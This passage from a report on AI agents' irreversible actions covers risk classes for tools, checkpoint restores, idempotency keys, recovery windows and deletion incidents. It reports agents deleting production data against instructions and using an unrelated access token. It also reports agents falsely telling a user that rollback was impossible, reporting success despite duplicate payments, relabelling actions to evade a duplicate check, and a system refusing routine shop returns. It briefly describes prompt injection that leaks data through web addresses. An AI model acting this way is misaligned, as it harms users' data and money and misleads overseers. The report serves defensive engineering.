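Waghmare and Sufi use these distinctions to define five classes, and they suggest a rule for each class about when an agent may act. The shop examples are illustrative.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | Reading an invoice | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | Editing a private file after saving a copy | Act, then tell the user |
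| R2 | Compensable at a limited, known cost | Making a booking with a fixed cancellation fee | Ask, or stay within an agreed budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Removing a colleague's access | Ask every time |
| R4 | Irreversible | Emailing a customer | Never act without explicit permission |

An action with several effects is classed by its worst one, and the software treats any action it doesn't recognise as R4. A business can lower a tool's class if it records a reason, such as a reliable backup, but not for disclosure.

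With help from AI, they rated 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. They rated 333 tools R0 (changes nothing), 31 R1, 18 R2, 39 R3 and 115 R4 (irreversible). Irreversible tools made up about a fifth of the total, but 57% of the tools that change anything.

This looks very different from Anthropic's finding that only 0.8% of agents' tool calls appeared irreversible. But the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it, and an agent may edit files a hundred times for every email it sends. The registry also isn't a representative sample of tools.

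The ratings are uncertain. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and gave a rating to 148, mostly by approving an AI's suggestions in batches. His ratings matched the draft for only 75 tools; he rated 67 as harder to undo than in the draft and six as easier.

| Draft class | Tools he rated | Kept the same class |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | 34 | 28 |
| R1 | 31 | 1 |
| R2 | 16 | 5 |
| R3 | 33 | 11 |
| R4 | 34 | 30 |

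The draft and the review mostly agreed about which tools change nothing and which are irreversible, but the review moved almost every tool that the draft called restorable (R1) to a higher class. This is worrying because R1 is the class in which an agent may change something without asking. The reviewer worked for the project and followed an AI's suggestions, so the review can't show which ratings are right. Still, the disagreement suggests that people should test a claim of reversibility before relying on it.

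Some of the disagreement came from unclear rules. If an action changes a record and also sends a notification, the draft rates only how well the record can be restored, so a reviewer who also counts the notification will give a higher rating.

### Why a tool's name doesn't settle its class

A single tool can do both harmless and irreversible things. A database tool called "query" might look up a customer or delete one, depending on the agent's command. Checking that the command starts with SELECT, the usual word for a lookup, isn't enough, because a lookup can call a function that changes data. During the review, the AI suggested R0 for a browser search tool because it had overlooked the tool's option to write results to a file.

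Whether an action can be undone also depends on circumstances that the command doesn't include. A deleted file can be restored if a backup exists, and emailing a document to its owner differs from emailing it to a stranger. Waghmare and Sufi reached the same conclusion from browser tests in which closing a tab lost some drafts but not others.

Labels supplied with tools don't reliably show which actions can be undone. An MCP tool can carry labels marking it as read-only, destructive, or able to interact with the outside world. Waghmare and Sufi converted these labels into their classes for 481 tools, and the result differed from their draft classification for 118. Ten tools classed as irreversible in the draft were labelled read-only. The draft may be wrong about some of them, but the MCP standard warns against trusting labels from an unknown source.

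Even an action that only reads data can be irreversible. To fetch a web page, the agent has to send the page's address to another computer. An attacker can trick the agent into putting private data in that address, and sending it leaks the data.

### Using the classes to decide when to ask

Waghmare and Sufi tested their classes on 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench. They calculated where the agent would have paused to ask for approval under different rules. In 949 runs, the benchmark had planted an attacker's instructions in the material the agent was working with. The attack succeeded in 47 of these runs, and the researchers could identify the action responsible in 29 of the 47.

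Their main rule combined the classes with a check for leaks. Once the agent had read any data, the rule treated every later action that could send data out as R4, unless the owner had approved the destination. They compared this rule with asking before every action that changes something.

| When the software asks | Attack actions covered, out of 29 | Prompts in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
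| Before severe actions only | 9 | 1,087 |
| Before every change | 18 | 1,895 |
| By reversibility, with the leak check | 29 | 1,904 |
| The same, but treating web visits as ordinary reading | 18 | 1,891 |

The last row shows that all 11 extra attacks were covered because the rule treated a web visit as a possible leak. Without that, the classes would have covered no more attacks than asking before every change. "Covered" means only that the user would have seen a prompt. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted in their prompts, so users might still approve many attacks even if every one triggered a prompt.

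The result for harmless runs is less encouraging for the hope that rating reversibility will reduce approval fatigue, because the main rule produced nine more prompts than asking before every change. Most prompts came from simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, where both rules produced the same number. The reversibility classes couldn't reduce the number of prompts there because almost nothing the agent changed counted as restorable.

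Waghmare and Sufi simulated making a backup before suitable additions to files, and this removed only one confirmation prompt from the harmless runs. Checkpoints should help much more with a coding agent that spends most of its time editing private files, but they are unlikely to replace many confirmations for an agent that mainly handles bookings and orders.

### Whether a sent email is irreversible

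Researchers disagree about which actions are irreversible and which can be compensated for. Waghmare and Sufi rate an email to an outsider as R4, and Kang and colleagues' POLAR gives it a reversibility score of zero. But *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes a sent email as compensable because the agent can send a correction.

The difference arises because Waghmare and Sufi ask whether anyone can take the information back, while Zhai and colleagues ask whether the task can still end acceptably. A correction is probably enough if an email gave the wrong date for a staff dinner, but it won't help if the email contained everyone's salaries. An email's class should therefore depend on what it contains and who receives it.

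Zhai and colleagues sort actions into four classes: those that change nothing, reversible, compensable and irreversible. They count a settled payment as irreversible, which is too strict for an ACH transfer, since its reversal period starts at settlement. They also define a "reversibility ratio" for a task:

reversibility ratio = tools that change nothing or are fully reversible ÷ all available tools

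The ratio does not depend on how often the agent uses each tool. If nine of the shop agent's ten tools are harmless and the tenth sends email, the ratio is 0.9 whether the agent sends one email or a thousand.

The paper's main claim is that an agent's ability to adapt is limited by how far its past actions can be undone. A more capable model still can't unsend an email. The claim follows from the paper's definitions, so it needs no experiment. It implies that developers can make an agent more adaptable by giving its tools a cancel function or moving irreversible steps to the end.

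They also tested how an agent should respond when its user changes the instructions partway through a task. Their method finds the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new instructions and rolls back to just before it. An AI judge scored the results 3.07 out of 5, compared with 3.17 when the agent undid everything and started again, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their method discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared with 11.41 for a full restart.

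As predicted, the score fell from 3.70 when all the tools were reversible to 2.92 when only a quarter were. But the score also fell, from 3.89 to 3.36, for an agent that knew the final instructions from the beginning and so had nothing to undo. Most of the decline therefore probably had another cause, such as harder tasks. The tools were also simulated, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well real companies handle cancellations.

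People have to choose the numbers behind POLAR's score, so it may not be more precise than a set of classes. In a test of 996 decisions, raising the required score from 0.80 to 0.85 cut the share of airline decisions with an acceptable option from 36.6% to 17.6%, while the retail share stayed at 100%. A small change in someone's estimate of a cancellation fee could decide whether an airline's agent is allowed to act.

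It is also unclear whether the score helps much more than simply refusing more often. Kang and colleagues tested a version that recognised only exact reversals. Their airline rules contained no exact reversals, so this version refused nearly every change, but it still raised one model's average task score by 0.087 points, compared with 0.080 for the full system.

POLAR refused 1,745 actions across the main tests, 833 of them because of an external effect. In the retail tests, it most often refused returns and exchanges of delivered goods, which are routine for a shop. POLAR also treats handing a conversation to a human as irreversible. The handoff may literally be irreversible, but blocking it would remove one of the safest options for an uncertain agent. POLAR can instead ask the user to confirm, which seems better for such cases, but Kang and colleagues have no reliable results for that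 version.

### Institutions that could make more actions reversible

Banks can void fraudulent transactions because people built procedures for doing so. Chan and colleagues propose extending such "rollback infrastructure" to more of the actions agents take. It would include the means of reversing an action and a standard way to request a reversal.

Rollbacks could make deals between agents safer. For example, before a shop's agent agrees to buy 500 lamps from a supplier's agent, the two businesses could agree to cancel the sale if an independent monitor finds that one agent manipulated the other. Rollbacks could also limit the spread of malicious messages between agents if the messaging system's operator removes the messages before other agents read them.

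Chan and colleagues argue that rollbacks are useful even if few organisations adopt them. That is true of changes inside one company, such as an agent's update to staff pay, but less true of an order for lamps, because the supplier has to accept the cancellation.

A supplier may have good reasons not to let customers' agents cancel orders. Frequent cancellations make it hard to plan stock, and somebody has to check each request. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments could intervene where the benefits outweigh these drawbacks, as US law already does for fraudulent card charges.

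New European rules show how this might work. Under the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*, a payment company must refund a customer who approved a payment because a scammer posed as one of the company's employees. The customer must report the fraud to both the company and the police. The main regulation will apply 21 months after it enters into force, according to Mondaq's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*.

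The refund compensates the victim even if nobody recovers the money from the scammer. It wouldn't cover an honest mistake by the shop's agent, and a general right to reverse such mistakes could be unfair to suppliers who had already delivered the goods.

Institutions also can't make every action reversible. Chan and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the problems that rollbacks might address, but a rollback could work only before anyone has read the leaked file. For physical harm, they recommend prevention or compensation. They also warn of moral hazard, where people take less care because somebody else bears the consequences of their mistakes. To counter this, they suggest offering rollbacks on insurance terms, so that users pay a premium or a share of each loss.

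### Which actions need a decision beforehand

Agents may not reliably recognise an irreversible action and stop by themselves. Liu and colleagues tested this with 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task and refuse or ask for clarification on the other. The best model handled both tasks correctly in only 59.5% of pairs.

The models also weren't noticeably more careful when a task would change something. On the versions where they should have stopped, they refused or asked in 63.0% of tasks that involved a change and 62.0% of tasks that only involved getting information. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account didn't have enough money. Newer models may do better, but software that enforces a payment limit doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

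Irreversibility alone isn't a good enough reason to interrupt the owner. A thank-you email is irreversible, but little can go wrong with it. She needs to decide beforehand when an action could do serious harm and she couldn't put it right afterwards. For the shop, these decisions might be:

- **Messages and publication:** Approve the content and recipients before the agent sends private information outside the shop or publishes anything important. Routine messages can follow an agreed template.
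- **Payments:** Set a list of suppliers, a spending limit and the permitted payment methods. Approve anything outside them, especially instant and cryptocurrency payments.
- **Deletion:** Have the software keep a copy, so that a person has to decide only when the agent wants to delete the last one.
- **Access:** Approve new users, removed users and changed passwords each time. These changes should be rare enough that the prompts aren't a burden.
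- **Physical equipment and promises:** Set safe limits for equipment such as the freezer, and approve shifts, prices and cancellations before other people start to rely on them.

Many of these decisions don't require a prompt for each action. The owner can also decide beforehand by setting a spending limit once, when she has time to think about how much the shop could afford to lose.

An agent can also make fewer irreversible mistakes by carefully ordering its steps. Atomix holds back emails until the rest of a task is ready. In the flight example, the agent should likewise find a suitable seat, and ideally reserve it, before cancelling the old booking. If the airline won't let the traveller hold both bookings, the agent should ask before giving up their only seat.

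## Repeating an action after a checkpoint is restored

Restoring a checkpoint can make an agent repeat an action that nobody can undo. Suppose the shop's agent pays a supplier's invoice for $1,240 and crashes while downloading the receipt. The software restores its latest checkpoint, saved just before the payment. In the restored context the invoice is still unpaid, so the agent pays it again. The bank had already made the first payment, so the supplier now has $2,480.

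The checkpoint was accurate, and the agent acted sensibly on it. Without the restore, the shop would only be missing a receipt. The owner could also cause the same double payment by rewinding the agent to fix something unrelated, such as a badly worded email draft.

### The output commit problem

This difficulty is much older than AI agents. Strom and Yemini dealt with it in their 1985 paper on recovering distributed systems. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues (2002) call it the output commit problem in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*. A printer can't erase a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has dispensed, so a system must not release output that depends on a state it may later abandon.

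The system could save a checkpoint before every output, but this takes a lot of time and storage. Many systems instead log everything unpredictable that happens to a program, such as each message it receives. After a crash, the system restores an older checkpoint and gives the program the same messages in the same order, which brings it back to where it was. In Strom and Yemini's method, programs can keep working while log entries are still being saved. But their patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, allows a message to leave the system only when everything it depends on has been saved in the log.

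This works because an ordinary program that starts from the same state and receives the same inputs produces the same output. A language model may not, so *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes logging every model output and tool response for reuse in a replay. Zhuang and colleagues' AgentRewind takes the steps before a checkpoint from its log instead of running them again. It can't reuse later steps, because the agent went back to do those differently.

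A log also leaves a small gap, because the software can crash after the bank makes a payment but before the log records it. If the software records the payment first, a crash may leave the log showing a payment that the bank never made. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, tried both orders in 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources. They made each workflow fail between the action and the record, then restored the latest checkpoint. Recovery wrongly repeated or skipped an action in 90 workflows when the action came first and in 93 when the record came first.

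Wu and colleagues chose the worst moment for the failure, so these figures don't show how often it happens. In 1,735 benchmark runs with randomly chosen checkpoints, only 2.3% had external effects that the restored agent had no record of. But few of those tasks acted on outside services, while much of the shop's monthly close does.

### How a request key prevents duplicates

The usual protection is an idempotency key, a unique code that the shop's software attaches to a payment. The bank stores the key with the result. If another request arrives with the same key, the bank returns the stored result instead of paying again.

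*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) distinguishes three things that may have happened when a request gets no answer. The table applies them to the supplier's payment.

| First request | Retry with the original key | Retry with a new key |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before the bank paid | One payment | One payment |
| Still in progress | One payment | Two payments |
| Paid, but not yet visible in the account | One payment | Two payments |

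In all three cases, an agent that checks the account will find no payment, so checking first isn't enough. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested this with simulated services and agents told to do everything exactly once. The most capable models usually checked before retrying. They duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs when the first request had gone through and only the reply was missing, but in 56% when the request was still in progress.

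Request keys helped much more. When Li changed the services so that every action that needed a key accepted one, duplicates fell from 28% of runs to 4%. None of the 432 retries that reused the original key for a request still in progress caused a duplicate. In the original services, which Li modelled on common practice, only two of the 11 kinds of action that needed a key accepted one. Services may also keep keys for only a limited time, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) warns that an expired key doesn't justify a retry.

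### Why the key can fail after a restore

Unlike Li's agents, a restored agent may not be able to see its first attempt or the key it used, because both came after the checkpoint. In that case it has no reason to check the account, so it writes the payment request again with a new key, and the bank can't recognise the repeat. Even with the model's randomness setting at zero, tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change what the model writes.

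*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a simulated bank that recognised repeated transfers by their reference codes. The agent ran in Claude Code but used the model Qwen3-32B. It sent the money twice in all ten runs where the software restored a checkpoint from just before the transfer, and in none of the ten runs without a checkpoint.

Ten runs is a small sample. If the true duplication rate were 75%, about one in 18 such experiments would still produce duplicates in all ten runs. The researchers also used only one model and placed the checkpoint where a restore would do the most damage. The experiment shows that a restore can defeat a working duplicate check, but the rate may be much lower in other setups. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) cites another study, Rubicon, in which agents changed the key in 29 of 66 recoveries.

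Saving the key before the checkpoint would keep it in the restored context, but the model would still have to use it. In Liu and colleagues' tests, two versions of GPT-5.6, Sol and Terra, each reused the right key in all 160 trials. A third version, Luna, did so in all 40 trials when the prompt listed only that key, but in 10 of 40 when the prompt also listed an invalid "candidate recovery key". In another 11 of those 40, it retried with the invalid key, which could have caused a duplicate.

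Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and products and found at least 45 reports of problems with the effects of tool calls. None of the 12 guaranteed that a tool call would take effect exactly once. In LangGraph, tools ran again when an agent resumed. A maintainer confirmed the problem and said it was hard to fix. CrewAI users reported repeated emails, and n8n users reported repeated charges. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit documentation that rewinding a session can't undo external effects.

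The survey shows that repeated tool calls are a common complaint, but not that restoring checkpoints causes most of them. In Claude Code's entry, for example, a tool ran again after the user approved it, and in Cursor's, an undo reverted other agents' work. The number of reports also depends on how many people use each product.

A restored agent may also still hold a permission that it has already used.

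### A log that the restore leaves alone

Zheng and colleagues propose a remedy, also called ACRFence, that would sit between the agent and its tools and log each irreversible action and its result outside the checkpoint. After a restore, a small language model would compare each new request with the log. It would ignore details that normally change between attempts, such as the reference code, and compare those that show what the agent is trying to do, such as the amount and the recipient.

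Suppose the log contains the payment of $1,240. If the restored agent asks to pay the same supplier the same amount, ACRFence returns the recorded result and the agent carries on as if it had just paid. If the agent asks to pay a different supplier, ACRFence blocks the request and shows the agent the earlier payment. The agent can go ahead only by explicitly starting a new branch with a separate identifier.

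This allows for both main reasons to restore a checkpoint. After a crash, the agent should usually continue as before, so it needs the old result. If the owner went back because the agent had paid the wrong supplier, the agent needs to make a different payment. The new branch permits that, but somebody still has to recover the first payment.

The comparison is harder when two genuine payments look alike. If the supplier had sent two invoices for $1,240 and the agent had paid only one before the crash, ACRFence might mistake the second payment for a repeat and return the first receipt, leaving the second invoice unpaid. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the model could misjudge a request or that somebody could deceive it. They didn't evaluate ACRFence, so they have no figures for how often either would happen.

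Neither Wu and colleagues nor Trofimov and Novikov tested ACRFence, though both papers cite it. Trofimov and Novikov did test similar ideas on agents whose code had failed after some of its actions had taken effect. Working in simulated apps for tasks such as shopping, these agents rewrote the code and continued rather than restoring a checkpoint. In 30 of 143 confirmed cases, the recovery did harm. Twenty of the 30 involved duplicates, and the others involved deleted data or new mistakes, such as ordering the wrong product.

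Trofimov and Novikov calculated what would have happened if software had treated any action that matched an earlier one as a repeat. It would have flagged every harmful action in 14 to 18 of the 30 harmful recoveries, depending on how strict the matching was. But in 30 cases, 23 of them harmless, it would also have flagged actions that the task required. For example, an agent that has emptied a shopping cart may need to add the same product again. ACRFence's model might distinguish such cases better than fixed rules, but nobody has shown that it can.

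They also ran a small live test in which the model labelled its own actions and the software returned the stored result for any repeated label. Across 17 cases with the model gpt-oss-20b, this didn't detectably reduce harm, because the model gave repeated actions new labels. In a version where the researchers supplied labels for the earlier actions, the software reported a conflict three times, and each time the model avoided it by using a new label.

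### Choosing a key that survives a rewrite

These results suggest that the software around the agent should choose the key. The key has to stay the same when the agent rewords a request but change when the payment is new. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) calculates the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and contents, and the approximate time. If the software rounded the time down to the hour, a payment at 10:58 and its repeat at 11:02 would get different keys. Rewording the payment note could also change the key, and two separate payments with the same details in the same hour would share one.

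*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) uses the action's position instead, such as step nine of run 42. That suits a fixed workflow, but a restored agent may take a different route and pay the supplier at step eleven. According to the same work, no controlled study has found a design that is reliable for every kind of task.

For the shop, the invoice number would probably be a better basis. It doesn't depend on how the agent words the request, and two invoices for $1,240 have different numbers. The software could handle each payment like this:

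1. Look up the invoice in a log outside the checkpoint.
2. If the log shows a completed payment, give the agent the recorded receipt.
3. If it shows an attempt with no result, retry with the same key if the bank still recognises it. Otherwise, ask the owner.
4. If it shows no attempt, create a key, save it in the log, and only then send the payment.

Saving the key first lets the software safely retry a payment when it has no record of whether the bank made it. *Nexus* (2026) similarly stores completed results under fixed identifiers, and it requires an explicit decision when the outcome is unclear. The shop would need a separate key for each instalment of an invoice, and an agent that supplied the wrong invoice number could still pay the wrong bill.

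Emails are harder because the service may not accept keys. The email service in Li's simulation didn't accept them, and new messages took two minutes to appear in search results. If the agent crashes while sending a reminder, the software could wait, check the sent messages and try again if the reminder isn't there. That might occasionally send a reminder twice, which does little harm. For a message that cancels an order or promises a discount, it would be better to ask the owner.

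Software could also prevent some repeats by listing the external effects since a checkpoint before the owner restores it. The list would show her that restoring the checkpoint won't reverse the payment to the supplier, and the agent should receive the same list in its restored context. The software could also hold the payment until the rest of the task has succeeded, as Atomix does with irreversible actions. The owner would then have fewer reasons to restore a checkpoint from before the payment.

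If a duplicate gets through anyway, the agent's report probably won't reveal it. In Li's tests, agents reported completing the task in 90% of the runs in which they duplicated something. A restored agent may have a record of only one payment, so the owner is more likely to find the other on her bank statement than in the agent's report.

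## Noticing a mistake before the recovery window closes

An owner who finds a duplicate payment on her monthly bank statement may be too late to reverse it, because US rules for ordinary bank transfers allow only five banking days. Any undo that expires has the same weakness. It works only if:

time to notice + time to decide + time to restore < recovery window

Sometimes she only has to start in time, for example by cancelling a scheduled deletion, and then the time to restore doesn't count.

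Noticing a mistake quickly doesn't help if the restoration fails. In 2017, an engineer accidentally deleted the live database of GitLab, which hosts software projects. Tokar (2026) recounts in *A Backup You Haven't Restored Is Just a Hypothesis* that the engineer noticed the problem within a second or two. But several of GitLab's backup systems turned out to be unusable, and the company had to rely on a copy made six hours earlier.

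### A simple model of noticing in time

The following model is only an illustration. It assumes that an unnoticed mistake is as likely to come to light in the next minute as in any other, however long it has been there. The time to notice then has an exponential distribution, and the chance of noticing within a window w is:

1 − e^(−w/τ)

τ is the average time to notice a mistake. If deciding and restoring must also happen within the window, the time they take is first subtracted from w. The table shows the chance of noticing for three values of τ.

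| Recovery window | Average of 1 minute | Average of 2 hours | Average of 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 39% | 0.4% | Under 0.01% |
| 48 hours | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 13% |
| 7 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 39% |
| 30 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 88% |

If people take two hours on average to notice a mistake, a 30-second delay before an email goes out lets them catch about one mistaken email in 240, while keeping deleted files for a week lets them reverse nearly all mistaken deletions. For people to catch 95% of mistakes, the window has to be about three times the average time to notice, or six hours in this case.

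The chance of noticing a mistake before the window closes can replace q in the earlier cost model, where undo is better for very harmful errors if q is larger than d, the share of errors a prompt catches. If mistakes take two hours to notice on average, the window has to be longer than about 27 minutes to beat a prompt that catches 20% of errors, and about 72 minutes to beat one that catches 45%. Most ways of keeping deleted data allow much more time than this, but a send delay of a few seconds is too short.

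The exponential assumption can be badly wrong, though, because some mistakes are easier to see than others. Suppose people notice half of all mistakes, such as emails to the wrong person, after an average of ten seconds, and the other half after an average of four hours. The overall average is still about two hours, but people catch 48% of mistakes within the 30-second delay instead of 0.4%. A brief send delay is so useful to people who write their own emails because they often see the mistake just as they click.

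Hidden mistakes cause the opposite error. Suppose 99 mistakes in 100 take an average of five minutes to come to light, and the other one takes an average of eight days. The overall average is again two hours, so the simple model predicts that a week is long enough to catch nearly every mistake. But about four in 1,000 would still be hidden after a week. Those few matter because they have more time to do damage before anyone notices them.

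The model also leaves out working hours. If the shop's agent finishes at midnight and the owner first looks at nine, a window shorter than nine hours will close before she can notice a mistake herself. Some mistakes are never noticed, however long the window lasts. In Dissanayake and colleagues' programming study, people who missed a fault were usually confident that the code was right, so they would have had no reason to come back and undo it.

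### How long current windows last

The next table lists some current recovery windows, mostly from the companies' own documentation. Railway hosts programs and databases, and its *Backups* gives the schedule for backing up "volumes", the virtual disks that hold customers' data. Roboflow's *Soft delete for projects, versions, and Workflows* describes a trash folder, and DBOS's *Database Application Disaster Recovery Made Easy* describes a database that users can return to any recent moment.

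| What the user can recover | Window | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent from Gmail | Several seconds | Nobody can recall it afterwards |
| Database on DBOS, free plan | 24 hours | Paying users can keep the history longer |
| Deleted Railway volume | 48 hours | Doesn't cover data deleted inside a database |
| Hermes Agent checkpoint | 7 days after the last activity in the project | 20 checkpoints per project, 500 MB in total |
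| Claude Code file copies | About 30 days after the last one | 100 most recent checkpoints in a session |
| Deleted Roboflow project | 30 days | Ends if somebody empties the trash |
| Railway backups | 6 days (daily), 27 days (weekly), 89 days (monthly) | Customers have to schedule them |

A limit on the number of checkpoints can close the recovery window long before the checkpoints are old enough to expire. Under the default limit Nous Research sets for Hermes, an agent that changes files in a new turn every two minutes loses its first checkpoint after about 40 minutes.

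Backups expire more gradually, but the longer someone takes to notice a mistake, the more correct work they lose by restoring a backup. Suppose the shop's owner has scheduled all three kinds of Railway backup, and the agent damages her customer records. If she notices after three days, she can restore a copy from less than a day before the damage. After two weeks, the daily copies from before the damage have expired, and the best remaining copy may be a week older than the damage. After seven weeks it may be a month older, and after 90 days there is none left.

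### Why a window can close early

A good backup gets harder to use as time passes. If the agent merges two customers' records on Monday and the owner notices that afternoon, she can restore Sunday's backup and lose very little. If she notices on Friday, restoring it would erase four days of orders, so she may prefer to separate the records by hand.

Other systems may also have copied the mistake. The accounting program might import the merged record on Monday night and the email service on Tuesday. Restoring the customer database would not correct either copy. *The Rollback Is the Product* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's article on releasing and reversing changes, gives the example of web pages that other servers have stored.

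Agents make both problems worse because they work faster than people read. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds and its user notices an error two hours later, the agent will have taken 720 more steps, many of which may depend on the error.

An agent that has permission to empty the trash can also end the recovery window early, even one as long as Roboflow's 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* describes how a developer lost 2.5 years of a website's records along with the snapshots meant for restoring them, although the story had "a happy ending of sorts". It would be safer to let the agent move things to the trash but let only a person empty it.

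### Three deletions and what came back

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, a programming service, when the agent deleted his live database. He had told it not to change any code without permission. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), the agent told him that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

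Replit, as well as Lemkin, reported the recovery. Its spokesperson told IT Brew, for *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*, that checkpoints had reversed the deletion and that the agent had "hallucinated" when it said otherwise. Fortune (2025) describes the recovery as manual, which may just mean that Lemkin did it without the agent's help.

The Stack points out that Replit's introductory documentation already said a rollback covers database changes. Lemkin could therefore have rolled back the whole time, and the agent's false answer only delayed his decision. He posted about the deletion on 18 July and about the successful rollback on 19 July. A delay like that could use up a 24-hour recovery window.

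The second case involved PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, had trouble with login details while working in the company's test environment. PocketOS's founder, Crane, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent decided to fix this by deleting a volume. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send the delete command to Railway. The live database and its backups disappeared in nine seconds.

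Crane alerted Railway within ten minutes, but after 30 hours the company still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. In the meantime he restored a three-month-old backup and helped his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. People were already arriving to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their reservations. The payment service also kept billing some newer customers who were missing from the restored database.

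On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reported that all of it had apparently come back. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the same and confirms that an agent used a stored token to delete the volume. It also says that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, and that the deletion had made the backups look unavailable. The nine-second figure and the agent's reasons come from Crane's account, which he wrote before the recovery.

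Crane noticed the deletion very quickly, so detection wasn't the problem. At the time, Railway kept a volume for 48 hours if a customer deleted it on the website but erased it immediately if a program deleted it. PocketOS officially had no recovery window, and it recovered its data from copies its founder didn't know about. Another customer had asked for help after deleting a volume the same way 11 days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), an employee replied that such a deletion was immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway (2026) extended the 48-hour window to deletions by programs, and it now also delays deleting the backups.

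The longer window still doesn't cover every deletion. In docrocket-mad's later support request, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a business asked for help 20 minutes after a command had wiped the contents of its database. It had read about PocketOS and expected the same recovery, but Railway's safeguards didn't cover data deleted inside an intact volume. The business had no backups, but it had saved a copy of the damaged files before restarting anything and was trying to rebuild the data from the database's log.

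The only source for the third case, from September 2026, is one developer's Reddit post, which has since disappeared. TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* reported his claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), he had asked the agent to test corrections on a copy of the project, called a mirror, and to leave the original alone. The agent had finished ten similar tasks without trouble.

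For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the mirror, so it wrote a script to delete the old one. According to Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, the mirror contained 614 links that looked like ordinary folders but led back to the original project. The script followed them and deleted what it found there. It logged 55,550 deleted files, of which only 7,332 belonged to the mirror.

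The script also damaged the project's local Git history. Git could still list the names of thousands of files but had lost their contents, and the developer had no other up-to-date copy. Neither news report mentions him getting the files back. Claude Code's rewind probably wouldn't have helped, because it doesn't track files that a script deletes.

Nobody could realistically have stopped these agents partway in the nine seconds and 103 seconds reported in the headlines. Whether the data came back depended on whether somebody had kept a copy that the agent's command couldn't reach, and whether the user could find out that the copy existed. It had little to do with how fast the agent acted.

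All three users also learned of the damage quickly, so these cases are a misleading guide to how quickly users notice mistakes in general. A missing database is hard to overlook and likely to be reported in the news. If an agent changes the due date on every fifth invoice, the mistake probably won't make the news, and the user may take months to notice it.

### Summaries of what changed

A summary of changes can help the user notice such errors sooner. It should be based on comparing the data before and after the task, because the agent's own description may repeat its misunderstanding. When a Hermes user rewinds the conversation without restoring files, Hermes compares the project with an earlier checkpoint and names the files the agent has changed since then. Its list of checkpoints also shows how many lines changed.

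A simple count can reveal a mistake. If the shop's owner asked the agent to correct three invoices and the summary says it changed 41, she knows something is wrong without reading any of them. The developer with the mirror could also have spotted the problem from the number of files, but they were gone by the time the script had counted them. For deletions, it is better for the software to list what it would delete before it deletes anything. Antipov likewise recommends checking deletion commands before they run.

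Avinash Rajeev of the consultancy PwC suggests in IT Brew that an agent should leave critical steps, such as updating a database, to a fixed script. The script can record who changed what and when, and save an "undo file" with the original state or the exact command to restore it. The user would then decide faster whether to undo a change, because they wouldn't have to work out what to reverse.

### Automatic checks

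A program can check for errors as soon as the agent finishes, even if the user is asleep or busy. IT Brew describes a cleaning company whose agent files reports of completed jobs. The agent might overwrite a good record with a bad one, which could affect payouts, so a second agent now holds new records in a temporary store. If it finds duplicates or signs of overwriting, an employee gets a notice and can undo the change.

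Large software companies routinely do this when they release new versions. paddo reports that Stripe released 5,978 changes to its payment software in a year and automatically rolled back 1,100 of them, or 18%, because they failed their checks. Stripe hasn't said how many of those were false alarms. A false alarm matters less here than it would with a confirmation prompt, since the software can undo the release without waiting for anyone and the developers can try again.

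Companies also release changes gradually. Vercel, which hosts websites, can show a new version of a site to 5% of users, then 10%, 25% and 50%, with six hours between stages. This limits how many people an error reaches before someone notices it, though it doesn't make anyone notice sooner. Similarly, the shop could send two of its customer emails, wait a day for replies, and then send the other 18.

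Checks can only find what somebody has thought to test. In April 2026, according to paddo, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code to three changes. One of them, an instruction to be less verbose, had passed several weeks of internal testing. A six-hour trial with 5% of users wouldn't have exposed a fault that people recognised only after weeks of use. In the shop, a program can check that the accounts balance and that no invoice was paid twice. It would have more trouble finding a discount given to the wrong customer, so the owner needs a longer recovery window for that kind of mistake.

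### Alerts while the agent is working

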